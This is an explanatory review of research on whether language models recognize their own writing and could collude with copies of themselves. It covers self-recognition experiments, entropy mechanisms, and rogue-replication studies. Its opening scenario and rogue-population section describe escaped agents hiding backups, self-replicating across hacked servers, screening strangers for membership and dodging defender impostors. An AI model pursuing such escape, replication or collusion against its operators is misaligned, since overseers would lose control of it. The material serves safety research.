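# Evidence on whether language models recognize and collude with copies of themselves

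## What a copy is, and what recognizing one would involve

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, run as many separate instances at once. Researchers have begun to ask whether a model can tell its own writing from other text, whether it treats that writing or its author differently, and whether several instances would work together against the wishes of the people running them. These questions matter mainly for AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, and especially for agents that nobody controls.

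Suppose an agent has escaped its operators and is running on a server without the owner's knowledge. It receives a message from an unfamiliar address. The sender claims to be another escaped instance of the same model with spare computing capacity, and asks where the agent keeps its backups so that it can help protect them. Answering would gain the agent an ally if the sender is honest, but would give the backups away if the sender works for the people trying to shut the agent down. The agent cannot inspect the sender's hardware, so it has to judge from the wording of the message, any replies to its questions, and perhaps a digital signature. A signature could link the sender to an earlier contact, but would not show what model the sender runs on or what it wants.

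*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports a milder version of this problem among agents in OpenAI's own evaluations in July 2026. One agent gave its notes to a newcomer that introduced itself as an exact duplicate. Other agents later began signing their messages to guard against impersonation.

The stranger in the example says it is the same model and implies that it is on the same side, but the second claim does not follow from the first.

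### Weights, copies and personas

A model's weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns input into output. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) uses "model" for the function that these weights and the network's architecture define, and distinguishes it from two kinds of instance. A physical instance is a piece of hardware running the model at a given time. A virtual instance is the model as it takes part in a single conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. In commercial service the two rarely correspond one to one, since one chip can process many conversations in parallel and one conversation can pass through data centres in several states.

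The virtual instance is the more useful unit for recognition because instructions and history belong to a conversation rather than a chip. A copy here means another running instance of the same weights, whatever its instructions or history. Training the weights further, for example on legal documents or towards a warmer tone, produces a fine-tuned variant. Its weights differ from the original's, so it is not a copy, although it may still write very much like the original.

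Studies of self-replication include more in their definition of a copy. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) defines a replica as a complete working system, including the weights, the application code and the runtime environment, which an agent deploys without human supervision. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) also includes the prompt and the harness, the program through which a model runs commands and uses tools. A replica that includes the prompt starts with its parent's task, whereas a copy in the plain sense may have any task.

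Two instances of one model share the same weights but might pursue opposite goals, such as when one negotiates for the buyer of a shipment and the other for the seller. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on AI individuality, describes how the weights that support the polite assistant Claude could also support a sneaky character called Fraud. Claude and Fraud are personas, which are characters that a model is told to play. The default persona is the Assistant, the helpful character that companies shape through the later stages of training and through standing instructions.

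A new instruction can change a model's persona without changing its weights. Fine-tuning can also change the persona, sometimes far more than the trainer intended. Beckmann and Butlin discuss emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code gives a model a broadly "evil" persona that also appears in unrelated conversations. A variant with nearly the same weights may therefore behave less like the original than a quite different model does.

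Goals can also pass between agents that have no weights in common. When Air and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, it could not transfer its own weights, because outside users can reach that model only through Anthropic's servers. The researchers instead gave it the weights of Qwen, a freely downloadable model, to install on the machine it broke into, so the model it left running was not a copy of itself. If Claude had also passed on its own instructions, the two models would have shared a goal but no weights. An agent could even spread by copying only its prompt and memory files and buying access to any suitable commercial model.

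The phrase "another instance of the same model" is thus vaguer than it looks. *This Is So Claude!* (Loi, 2026) cites work by Douglas and colleagues that distinguishes six ways to draw the boundary of an AI self, including by weights, single instance, lineage and character. Weights are the easiest of these to define exactly, but matching weights indicate that two agents share goals only to the extent that their personas and instructions also match.

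### Five abilities that need separate evidence

A model that recognizes its own writing would need several other abilities to conspire with its copies, and an experiment on one of these abilities usually doesn't show whether the model has the others. Still, reports that a model "knows its own writing" can easily lead readers to imagine copies conspiring.

Self-recognition is a model's ability to distinguish text that its own weights produced from text by other models or people. To demonstrate it, an experimenter must show that the model does better than guessing and isn't just reacting to features, such as length or neat formatting, that happen to correlate with authorship in that sample.

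Self-preference is distinct from recognition and means rating one's own output higher than its quality warrants. It is hard to test whether a rating is too high, since a model whose answers really are better should give them higher marks. A model could recognize its own essay and still mark it fairly. It could also overrate the essay without recognizing it, because the same habits and mistakes affect both its writing and its marking.

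Cooperation depends on a judgment about the other agent rather than about a text it wrote. It also carries a risk that grading an essay does not, because an agent that shares resources with a stranger may lose them. In cooperation experiments, the experimenter can tell a model that its partner is a copy, or give it a similarity signal, which is information about how alike the two agents' decisions are. If the model then cooperates, the experiment shows how it acts on that belief, but not whether it could have reached the belief unaided.

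Copies may also act alike without recognizing each other, since the same weights tend to produce similar choices in similar situations. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises the concern that misaligned behaviour might correlate across instances. To an outside observer, many agents separately making the same bad choice could look much like agents following a plan.

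Signalling means passing information to the other agent, and it is worrying when human readers miss it. The sender must be able to hide the information in a message, and the receiver must be able to extract it. Agents may be willing to cooperate but lack this skill, and they can cooperate without communicating if each correctly expects the other to do its part. A successful hidden message also doesn't show that the agents are copies, because two unrelated programs can exchange one if somebody has given them the same secret code.

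Agents collude when they work together for an advantage that their operators did not intend and would not accept. The definition depends on what operators want because companies deploy teams of agents to share notes and divide up work. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes a difficult balance between getting that cooperation and avoiding collusion. Agents can collude in plain English if nobody reads their messages, and they can collude with agents built on other models. So even a clear case of copies colluding is weak evidence that they did it *because* they were copies. A better test would put agents with different weights in the same situation and check whether they collude less.

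### The rogue-population scenario

The opening example assumes agents outside human control. A rogue population is many such agents acting against human wishes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, introduced the "rogue replication" threat model in 2024. As Air and colleagues summarize it, METR treated autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. Replication makes them hard to stop because switching off one machine leaves every other copy running. RepliBench, a set of tests that Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built in 2025, splits the ability to replicate into four parts: obtaining resources, getting model weights out of their owner's control, installing them on new computers, and staying there for long periods. The five models they tested could do many of these tasks but posed no credible threat of self-replication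 at the time.

That verdict no longer reflects what models can do. In May 2026, Air and colleagues showed that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, could break into a vulnerable server and set up a working replica, which then did the same to the next server. After a single human prompt, one chain ran through four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers had told the agents to replicate and had made the targets easy, with one flaw each and no layers of defence. The experiment is good evidence that models can replicate across weakly defended servers, but it didn't test whether they would try unasked.

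*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) lists two kinds of rogue behaviour that had already happened outside the laboratory by October: AI systems breaking into other people's computers and breaking out of their own confinement. Full escape was still hypothetical, though perhaps near. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that Anthropic warned the same month that self-replicating AI would arrive soon.

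A population of copies might not share a common purpose. In a rogue-replication version of the speculative scenario *AI 2027*, 70% of the rogue agents pursue income, 20% cyberwarfare, 7% miscellaneous goals and 3% destruction. A leaked model then replaces most of the existing agents. The percentages are invented, but the arrangement is plausible. If one leaked model is much better than the alternatives, criminals, governments and runaway agents will all have reason to run it, and an agent would then meet many copies of itself that are not its allies.

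Defenders would also have reasons to want a view from inside a group of copies. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes a swarm of modestly capable replicating agents that is hard to eradicate because it is spread across cloud servers and consumer devices. Cutting off computing power or networks might contain it, but if any dormant copies survive when the defenders restore service, they are roughly back where they started. They therefore need to find the dormant copies as well as the active ones. They would also need to know who was behind the agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, identified attribution as a key need.

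An impostor is an agent that a defender sends into the population to pose as a member. It may run on a different model, a fine-tuned variant, or the same weights as the population, in which case it is a same-weights impostor. If the population accepted it, it might learn where other members run and what they plan. This use of impostors is a fairly natural inference from what defenders need. Gruetzemacher takes up a countermeasure from earlier work by Vermeer, a "hunter/killer" AI that would track down and destroy rogue agents, but it would probably need to be as unconstrained as they are. An impostor that mostly listens might need less freedom. The mere possibility of impostors might also help defenders, since members that suspect every stranger must spend effort on checks and will sometimes turn away real allies.

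### How much a passed check is worth

A membership test is any check an agent uses to decide whether another agent belongs to its population. For example, the agent could simply ask the other for a few paragraphs and judge whether they read like its own prose. Two numbers describe how well a test works: the hit rate, which is the share of members it accepts, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of outsiders it accepts.

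A hypothetical test has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 30%. If 1,000 strangers claim membership and 100 of them are telling the truth, the base rate, or the share of claimants who are members, is 10%.

| | True members | Outsiders | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pass the test | 90 | 270 | 360 |
| Fail the test | 10 | 630 | 640 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 90 of the 360 strangers who pass are members, so a stranger who passes is an outsider three times out of four. Nearly every member passes the test, but there are so many outsiders that even the modest share of them who pass outnumber the members.

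The likelihood ratio gives the same result more quickly. It is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, and it measures how far one passed test should move belief. The rule is

odds after passing = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Before the test, the odds of membership are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. Passing multiplies them by 3, which gives 1 to 3, the 25% in the table. If half of the strangers were members, the same pass would move the odds from 1 to 1 to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. An agent in hiding would have to guess the base rate, and a defender could lower it by sending more impostors.

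A second test helps to the extent that it measures something the first did not. If two tests each have a ratio of 3 and make their errors independently, passing both multiplies the odds by 9, which raises the probability of membership in the first example to 50%. If the agent judges two writing samples on the same mannerisms, passing both would multiply the odds by much less than 9, because an imitator good enough to pass once will probably pass again.

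The false-alarm rate also depends on who the outsiders are. A rate measured on ordinary chatbots may be far too low for an opponent that has practised imitating members. Loi points out that a human parodist or another model can write recognizably like Claude, and that Claude can write unlike itself when told to. Good imitation raises the false-alarm rate, and members that write out of character lower the hit rate. If a test responds only to the weights, it will accept a same-weights impostor as often as a true member, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the test doesn't change the odds.

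## Can models identify their own writing when asked?

A membership test based on prose style depends on how well a model can recognize its own writing. Researchers study this ability by asking the model who wrote a text. Self-recognition that shows in the model's answer is called explicit recognition. A model may also have implicit recognition, which means it processes its own text differently but can't report the difference.

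Since 2024, some teams have reported that models recognize their own writing more often than they would by chance, and others have reported that they don't. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in how the teams asked the question, which other texts they compared with the models' own, and how they defined success.

### Four ways to ask

In a paired test, the model sees two texts that respond to the same prompt and picks the one it wrote. In a single-text test, it sees one text and answers yes or no to whether it wrote it. In a naming test, it picks the author from a list of candidates. A fourth design is based on the security questions banks use to identify callers. A model invents a question whose answer should reveal whether it is talking to itself, several models answer it, and the first model tries to pick out its own answer.

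| Format | Score from guessing | Habits that distort the score |
|---|---|---|
| Two texts, pick your own | 50% | Favouring the first or last text, the longer one or the better one |
| One text, yes or no | Depends on how many of the texts are the model's own | Leaning towards "yes" or "no" whatever the text |
| Name the author from a list of ten | 10% | Naming only well-known models |
| Security question with two, three or five answers | 50%, 33% or 20% | Favouring a position or the better answer |

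A paired test is easier because the model only has to pick the text that looks more like its own work. With a single text, it also needs a threshold for how familiar the text must look before it answers yes. A model that would rank two texts correctly can still score poorly on single texts if its threshold is too high or too low. An agent that receives a message from a stranger usually has only that one text to judge, although it could write its own reply to the same prompt and compare the two.

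### News summaries

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) measured whether models recognize their own work as a first step towards finding out whether that recognition makes models favour it. They took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections that included human-written summaries, and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2 summarize the same articles. They made punctuation and capitalization uniform and showed each pair of summaries twice, once in each order.

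GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those of GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and humans with 73.5% accuracy. The two weaker models also scored above 50% overall, but Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from human ones, not from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. All three models were most accurate when the other summary was human-written, so they may have been at least partly recognizing machine-written text in general.

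The order of the summaries also strongly affected the models' choices. When the two summaries swapped places, GPT-4 changed its choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%, averaged over questions about authorship and quality. Llama 2 was therefore choosing mostly by position. Averaging its confidence over both orders removes this effect but leaves only small differences in confidence to measure.

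When the models judged summaries one at a time, all their scores dropped, and only GPT-4 could still tell authors apart to any useful degree. But GPT-4 very rarely said it had written a summary, even when it had. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to claim summaries they had not written.

GPT-4 could score well while denying authorship because of how the researchers calculated the score. They divided the probability the model gave to "yes" for its own summary by the sum of its "yes" probabilities for that summary and the rival one. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 4% on its own text and 1% on someone else's. It will answer "no" both times, so its answers alone would suggest that it can't tell the texts apart, but its score is 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%.

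Panickssery and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 labelled examples. Both models then scored above 90% in paired tests on articles they had not seen, and what they learned on one news collection carried over to the other. The summaries therefore contained enough information to identify their author, and a little training taught the models to use it. This result is little evidence of what models do without such training, since a separate program trained on labelled texts can also learn to attribute them. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how well models describe their own behaviour, reports that such classifiers already trace text to its source model with high accuracy.

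### Human text is the easy case

The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) includes a harder recognition task. The model reads the opening of a human-written passage, writes a continuation, and later has to tell its own continuation from the real one. Several larger models succeeded, but the small Llama 2 model that had succeeded with news summaries did not. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results as mixed, with some models clearly above chance.

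Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, used both kinds of task to find out what a model relies on when it recognizes its own writing. They used about 1,000 texts from each of four datasets: two of news summaries, one of short tasks on Wikipedia articles, and one of continuations from Laine and colleagues' collection. They tested the chat version of Llama 3 8B and the base version, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

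In paired tests, the chat model identified its own text when it was paired with a human's in all four datasets, and when it was paired with another AI model's in three of them. But it was using length as a clue, and it tended to write longer texts than the humans did. When the researchers trimmed all texts to the same length, its ability to tell its own work from that of other chat models largely or wholly disappeared. It could still tell its work from human writing, though mostly less well than before. The researchers suggest that chat models sound alike because they go through similar training.

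Relying on length isn't obviously cheating, however. The base model also used length, but it treated longer texts as someone else's when its own were the longer ones. The chat model used length correctly, perhaps because it had learned something true about how it writes. Whether that counts as self-recognition depends partly on the definition. Length would be almost useless as a membership test, because any impostor can write at length.

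The single-text results were weaker but still positive. The researchers compared the probability of a "yes" answer for the chat model's text with the probability for the human's. The chat model gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text in 57%, 61% and 66% of cases in three datasets. In the Wikipedia dataset the figure was 52%, too close to guessing to count. The base model's figures were between 48% and 51% in every dataset, which suggests that the chat model gained the ability in its later training. The ability was modest, though, and this test only required telling the model's text from human text. A rogue agent looking for its copies would have the harder task of distinguishing them from other AI agents.

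### Picking the best answer

*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) compared models only with other models. Ten models, including Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 3, each wrote 500 security questions. Many of the questions called for an arbitrary choice, such as inventing an entity and giving it three unique attributes. Such questions have no correct answer, but a model with information about its own tendencies could guess what it would have answered.

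The team sampled 300 questions from each model and had every model answer them without knowing what they were for. They discarded answers that named a model or its maker, since a phrase such as "I am Claude" would reveal who wrote the answer. Each model then tried to pick its own answer from sets of two, three or five, for more than 45,000 choices in all.

Some models picked their own answers more than half the time in the two-answer version. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's in 88% of cases. If it had been recognizing its own writing, it should also have scored above 50% against models closer to it in quality, but it scored exactly 50% against its sibling models Sonnet and Haiku. GPT-3.5 picked its own answer over Claude 3 Opus's only 30% of the time and scored below 50% against all nine other models.

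A model that scores well below 50% is responding to a real difference between the texts but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Davidson and colleagues noticed that the models largely agreed on whose answers to choose, and that their ranking resembled public leaderboards of model ability, with GPT-4 as the main exception. When asked which answer they had written, the models seemed to pick the one they rated highest. The overall pattern stayed the same when the team instead asked which answer each model *preferred*.

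The researchers tentatively suggest that this happens because developers train chat models on human judgments of which answers are better, so a model may come to treat any answer that would earn a high rating as something it would write. If human raters at different companies have similar tastes, the companies' models would end up with similar rankings. The ranking weakened when the researchers showed the models answers to two unrelated questions, whose quality is harder to compare.

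The same rule could produce much of the pattern in the news summaries. GPT-4 was the strongest of the three models and scored highest, while Llama 2 failed against the two stronger models. All three did best against human summaries, which the models also tended to rate lower. But if GPT-4 were simply ranking summaries by quality, it would have rejected Llama 2's more easily than GPT-3.5's, and it didn't. Davidson and colleagues point to other differences that might explain the conflict, including the earlier study's short, structured texts and smaller set of models.

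The order of the answers had a large effect here too. Given two answers, the smaller Llama 3 model chose the first about 90% of the time. Claude 3 Opus leaned towards the last, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no bias with two answers but leaned towards the last with three or five. These biases were stronger when the answers were longer.

On selected questions, some models picked their own answer more than 90% of the time, and the researchers thought that a series of such questions might allow reliable self-recognition. But they found those questions by searching the results for high scores, and such a search will turn up some that are high by chance. High scores also tended to go with characteristic openings, such as a compliment or a polite refusal, which another model could easily copy. When answers were limited to 100 words, Claude 3 Opus recognized 62% of its plain answers and 82% of those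 with a preamble, while the larger Llama 3 rose from 67% to 88% when its answer included a refusal. The questions were also specific to particular models, and at most five of the ten models scored above 70% on any single question.

### Ten models asked to claim or name an author

The largest negative result comes from *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), which tested ten models current that autumn: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, in response to prompts for stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then said whether it had written each of the 2,000 texts and, in a separate task, named each text's author from the list of ten.

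On the yes-or-no question, the models' accuracy averaged 82.1% for short texts and 72.3% for long ones. A model that answered "no" every time would score 90%, because only 100 of the 1,000 texts are its own. Most of the models scored lower than that.

The average score fell on the longer texts, even though they contain more evidence of style. The lowest score was 11.4%, close to the 10% a model would get by always answering "yes". It belonged to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which claimed nearly every text as its own and was the only model that mostly said yes at that length. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never said yes, and GLM claimed nearly half of the texts.

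The 90% baseline is a fair warning against taking 82% as success, but a score below it doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability. In terms of the hit rate and false-alarm rate,

accuracy = 0.1 × hit rate + 0.9 × (1 − false-alarm rate).

A model exceeds 90% accuracy only if its hit rate is more than nine times its false-alarm rate (a likelihood ratio above 9). Many useful tests have a lower ratio. The table compares a hypothetical model that has some real ability with two that ignore the text. It also gives the F1 score, which Bai and colleagues report. F1 combines the hit rate with precision, the share of texts the model claims as its own that it did write, and is high only when both are high.

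| Behaviour | Own texts claimed (of 100) | Others' texts claimed (of 900) | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0% |
| Always "yes" | 100 | 900 | 10% | 18% |
| Some real ability | 60 | 90 | 87% | 48% |

The third model has a likelihood ratio of 6, so a "yes" from it is useful evidence, yet it ranks below the model that always says no. F1 ranks the three more sensibly. None of the ten real models reached an F1 of 30%, so none gave answers nearly as good as the third model's. Most of the higher F1 scores came from models that claimed a large share of all the texts as their own.

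F1 still can't show whether a model that never answers "yes" can recognize its own writing, because its score is zero either way. One of GPT-5's recorded chains of reasoning leaned towards "no" on the grounds that the model shouldn't claim authorship without being certain. That could be a trained habit of caution, and Bai and colleagues accept that companies may have deliberately trained their models not to recognize themselves, to avoid any appearance of self-consciousness. It could also be a way to maximize accuracy. When only one text in ten is its own, a model gets the most answers right by answering "yes" only when the evidence has a likelihood ratio above 9. If the ratio never exceeds 6, the model should always answer "no", and its answers would look exactly like those of a model that can't recognize anything.

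The naming task avoids some of this problem because a model has to name an author. Average accuracy was 10.3% at one text length and 10.9% at the other, compared with 10% for random guessing (the paper is inconsistent about which figure belongs to which length). Between 94% and 98% of all guesses went to GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of the texts. Depending on the length, four or five of the ten models named themselves at least once, and GPT-4.1 named itself every time.

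Naming a text's author tests more than self-recognition, though. A model that always recognized its own work and guessed evenly among the other nine authors for everything else would score only 20%, and the results are clearly below that. But a model that named itself on 30% of its own texts and was right about the others one time in ten would score 12%, which is hard to distinguish from the reported results.

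A model also needs correct information about its own name. GPT-5 sometimes called "gpt-5" a fake name because its training data predated its release. The researchers asked each model ten times who it was, and every model except GLM always gave the right family. GLM said it was Claude half the time, so when it attributes one of its own texts to Claude, it may be identifying the text as its own.

In their stated reasoning, the models treated GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini as the top models and credited them with whatever was well written. This points to the same habit that the security questions revealed. GPT-5 attributed one text to Claude because it used the construction "not merely X but Y". Gemini had actually written it, and Gemini used "not merely" more often than any other model in the study. Telling the models in advance that each text was by one of the ten listed models made very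 little difference.

### Why the studies disagree

Set side by side, the studies turn out to have measured rather different abilities.

| Study | Rivals to the model's own text | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | Humans and two other models | Higher confidence in its own summary of a pair | 73.5% for GPT-4 (chance 50%) |
| Ackerman and Panickssery | Humans, judged singly | Higher probability of "yes" on its own text | 52% to 66% (chance 50%) |
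| Davidson and colleagues | Other models only | The answer it chose | Above or below 50%, mostly following answer quality |
| Bai and colleagues, yes or no | Other models only | The answer it gave | 82.1% and 72.3% (always "no" gives 90%) |
| Bai and colleagues, naming | Other models only | The name it gave | 10.3% and 10.9% (chance 10%) |

The positive results come from tests that included human writing and measured the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers. The clearest failures come from tests that used only AI writing and counted only the model's final answer. Both results can be right, because a chat model may assign slightly more probability to "yes" on its own text than on a human's and still be unable to say which of ten chatbots wrote a given essay.

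A reluctance to say yes need not stop an agent that runs its own weights from identifying its own writing, because it can read the probabilities of its answers and set its own threshold. If it has labelled samples, it can also fine-tune a model to recognize its writing, and the news-summary experiment suggests that a few hundred examples could be enough. An agent that reaches its model through a company's servers may have only the text of the model's answer to go on.

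The evidence on models not trained for this task, though, suggests that an agent would learn very little by asking itself whether another AI's message was its own writing. Llama 3 lost most of its ability to tell its own texts from those of other AIs once the texts were the same length, and the ten models in the security-question study mostly chose based on quality. A rogue agent that judged by quality would tend to accept strong models as copies of itself and might reject a real copy that had written something clumsy.

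### Results since late 2025

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, confirmed that models struggle to recognize their own writing when shown a single text, then tried to improve their performance. They used three open-weight models of about 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. When asked whether they had written a given text, the models averaged 39%, 49% and 49% accuracy, all below the 50% expected from guessing.

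The researchers suspected that the models had the relevant information internally but that it didn't reach their answers. They recorded each model's internal activity as it read its own texts and other authors' texts, and identified the patterns typical of each group. For each new text, they calculated which group the model's activity matched better, then altered its internal state so that it would give the corresponding answer. The averages rose to 83%, 66% and 88%.

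Those numbers don't show that the models learned to recognize themselves, because the added calculation decides who wrote the text and the model only gives the matching answer. They do suggest that the difference between a model's own text and other text is present inside the model, which fits the finding in *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) that chat models process their own text with less uncertainty than other models' text. Human writing was again the easiest to separate from the Qwen and DeepSeek models' own, while the Llama model did better against ChatGPT's texts. Qwen's accuracy reached 99.5% against human texts but only 66% against Llama's. Although the DeepSeek model has the same base as Qwen, the method could still tell their texts apart 74% of the time when applied to Qwen and 86% when applied to DeepSeek.

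*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) measured 15 abilities, including self-recognition, in 18 models. It adapted the self-recognition task from Laine and colleagues. The model first continues a human-written passage from its opening 128 characters. It then sees its own continuation and the human's, labelled only as the work of two "entities", and has to say which entity it is. In a second version, it sees such a pair as an example and has to match two new texts to the same two authors. Guessing scores 50% on both versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to score above 50 on all 15 abilities, including self-recognition. Three people who tried the task in a pilot got everything right.

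Neither version isolates self-recognition well. A model can pass the first by noticing which text sounds like a chatbot, since the only alternative is human text. It can pass the second by matching styles to the example it has just seen, without knowing which author it is. Matching could still be useful to an agent that has kept a sample of a known copy's writing, but the benchmark tests it only against human text. The newest models in the benchmark date from August 2025, about a year before it came out. *Strangers to Themselves*, published the same month as the benchmark, still describes whether models recognize their own text as contested.

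## What a model picks up on when it reads its own text

Zhou and colleagues found signs of implicit recognition in three small models. In Qwen, these signs became clearer when they asked about authorship. The internal patterns for Qwen's own text moved away from the others, while those for human and ChatGPT text became harder to tell apart.

Researchers have since tried to identify the difference, and the possibility they have studied most is how well a model can predict a text as it reads.

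### Surprise and entropy

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Surprise measures how unlikely the token that actually came was: if the model had given it probability p, its surprise is −log p. Entropy measures how uncertain the model was beforehand. It is the average surprise the model should expect:

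H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. With natural logarithms, the unit for both is the nat. Suppose that only two words can come next, "tea" and "coffee".

| Probabilities | Surprise of "tea" | Surprise of "coffee" | Entropy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tea 50%, coffee 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Tea 90%, coffee 10% | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.33 |
| Tea 99%, coffee 1% | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.06 |

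In the second row, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.33 nats.

Text is on-policy for a model if the model produced it by sampling from its own probabilities, and off-policy if it came from anywhere else. In on-policy text, surprise equals entropy on average, because the model picks each word with the probability it assigns to that word. In off-policy text, words to which the model assigns low probabilities can appear more often than those probabilities imply.

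### Lower uncertainty on its own text

In *From Simulation to Enaction* (May 2026), Asvin G. and Jack Lindsey had five chat models answer the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work. They then measured each model's entropy as it read all five sets of answers. The models were versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi with 27 to 72 billion parameters. Each had lower average entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. One model's writing being easier to predict would not explain this result, because all five should then have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers.

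The gap grew with model size, from near zero at about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. For comparison, moving from the second row of the table to the third lowers entropy by 0.27 nats. These figures are averages, but an agent checking whether a stranger is a copy of itself would have to judge a single message. G. and Lindsey don't report how often a single answer from another model reads as smoothly as one of the reader's own, so their figures don't give a hit rate or a false-alarm rate.

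The base version of Llama showed no gap, so the effect must come from later training. To see when it appears, the researchers used OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model whose developers released versions from several stages of its training. The gap was essentially absent in the base model. It appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues, but only for text in the Assistant's turn. It spread to text outside that turn after preference training, which taught the model to prefer the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions then widened it. Neither supervised fine-tuning nor preference training requires a model to practise on its own output, so recognition may be a by-product of learning to write as one particular character.

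Where text appears in a conversation affects a model separately from who wrote it. Llama had lower entropy on text in the Assistant's turn than in the user's turn, whoever had written it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, isolated the effect of position by placing identical text in the Assistant's turn, the user's turn or the operator's standing instructions. In 13 of 25 open models, the internal state distinguished text in the Assistant's turn from text in the other positions. When asked, seven of those 13 also answered that they had written the text in the Assistant's turn, and none of the other 12 did. When the researchers replaced the internal values that distinguished this text with those for a user's message, the claims almost disappeared.

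Those seven models were responding to where text appeared in a transcript, and a message from another agent would normally appear elsewhere, as user text or tool output. But position can't explain all of G. and Lindsey's result, because Llama's own answers still had the lowest entropy when they were in the user's turn and when the researchers removed the turn markers.

### How surprise raises and lowers entropy

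To find out why a model's own text keeps its entropy low, G. and Lindsey gave Llama a fixed piece of text and added one more word. They varied the word from the model's first choice to much less likely ones, and measured how uncertain the model then was about what would follow. The results roughly fitted a straight line:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β.

Here H is the entropy before the added word, S is the word's surprise, and H′ is the entropy after it. The number a is positive and was similar in every setting tested. A word that is more surprising than expected therefore raises entropy, and a less surprising one lowers it. In the table's second row, where the expected surprise is 0.33, "tea" would lower the next entropy and "coffee" would raise it.

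The number β is the change in the model's uncertainty after a word exactly as surprising as expected. It was near zero for the base model and for the chat model reading ordinary web pages, but strongly negative for the chat model in chat format. When the chat model is answering a user, its uncertainty falls unless it encounters a surprising word. Its own answers seldom contain words it would not have chosen, but another model's answers often do.

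G. and Lindsey also tested whether surprise causes the change. Entropy rose when they shifted the model's internal state towards the pattern that goes with high surprise, and fell when they shifted it towards the low-surprise pattern. This is good evidence that surprise affects entropy, but they think it explains only part of the gap, and they don't know how the model converts surprise into entropy.

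Surprise is also a poor clue when the model reading a text isn't given what the writer was responding to. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) tried to distinguish news summaries by four small models from human ones. The score was the chance that a randomly chosen summary by the model would rank above a randomly chosen human one, so guessing scores 50%. Ranking by average surprise scored at least 97% for all four models when the model was given the article and the instructions, but only 32% to 52% when it was given the summary alone. The lowest score was for a Ministral model, to which the human summaries were less surprising than its own, perhaps because they were in its training data.

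A simple classifier that Ardoin and colleagues trained on the models' internal states scored about 99% or more without the instructions, so those states evidently contain clues other than surprise. But the classifier learned from labelled examples and only had to reject human writing, so its score is little evidence that one chatbot can be distinguished from another. An agent that receives an unexpected message would have a harder task, because it would lack the instructions behind the message and perhaps labelled samples too.

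### What the model's answer depends on

A model needn't rely on surprise when asked whether it wrote a text. Llama 3 8B found its own text less surprising than the human version in 54% to 99% of pairs, depending on the dataset. But Ackerman and Panickssery found that its choices in paired tests correlated only weakly with which text was less surprising, at 0.16 or below. In most cases the model would have done better by picking the less surprising text. That method would have helped little against a closely related model, a version of Llama 2. Llama 3 8B found its own news summaries less surprising than that model's only 46% of the time in one collection and 53% in the other.

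The same researchers looked for what did control the answer. They recorded the model's internal state as it correctly judged who had written each text, then subtracted the average for human texts from the average for its own. This gave them a self-recognition direction, a pattern of internal activity that they could add to the model, subtract or remove.

Adding enough of this direction at a middle layer, one of the successive steps in which a model processes text, made the model claim to have written every text in the test, and subtracting it made the model deny having written any of them. Neither change had much effect on its answers on an unrelated task about recognizing people's names. Removing the direction reduced the share of texts the model claimed from about 50% to under 30%, which suggests the model normally uses the direction but doesn't depend on it entirely.

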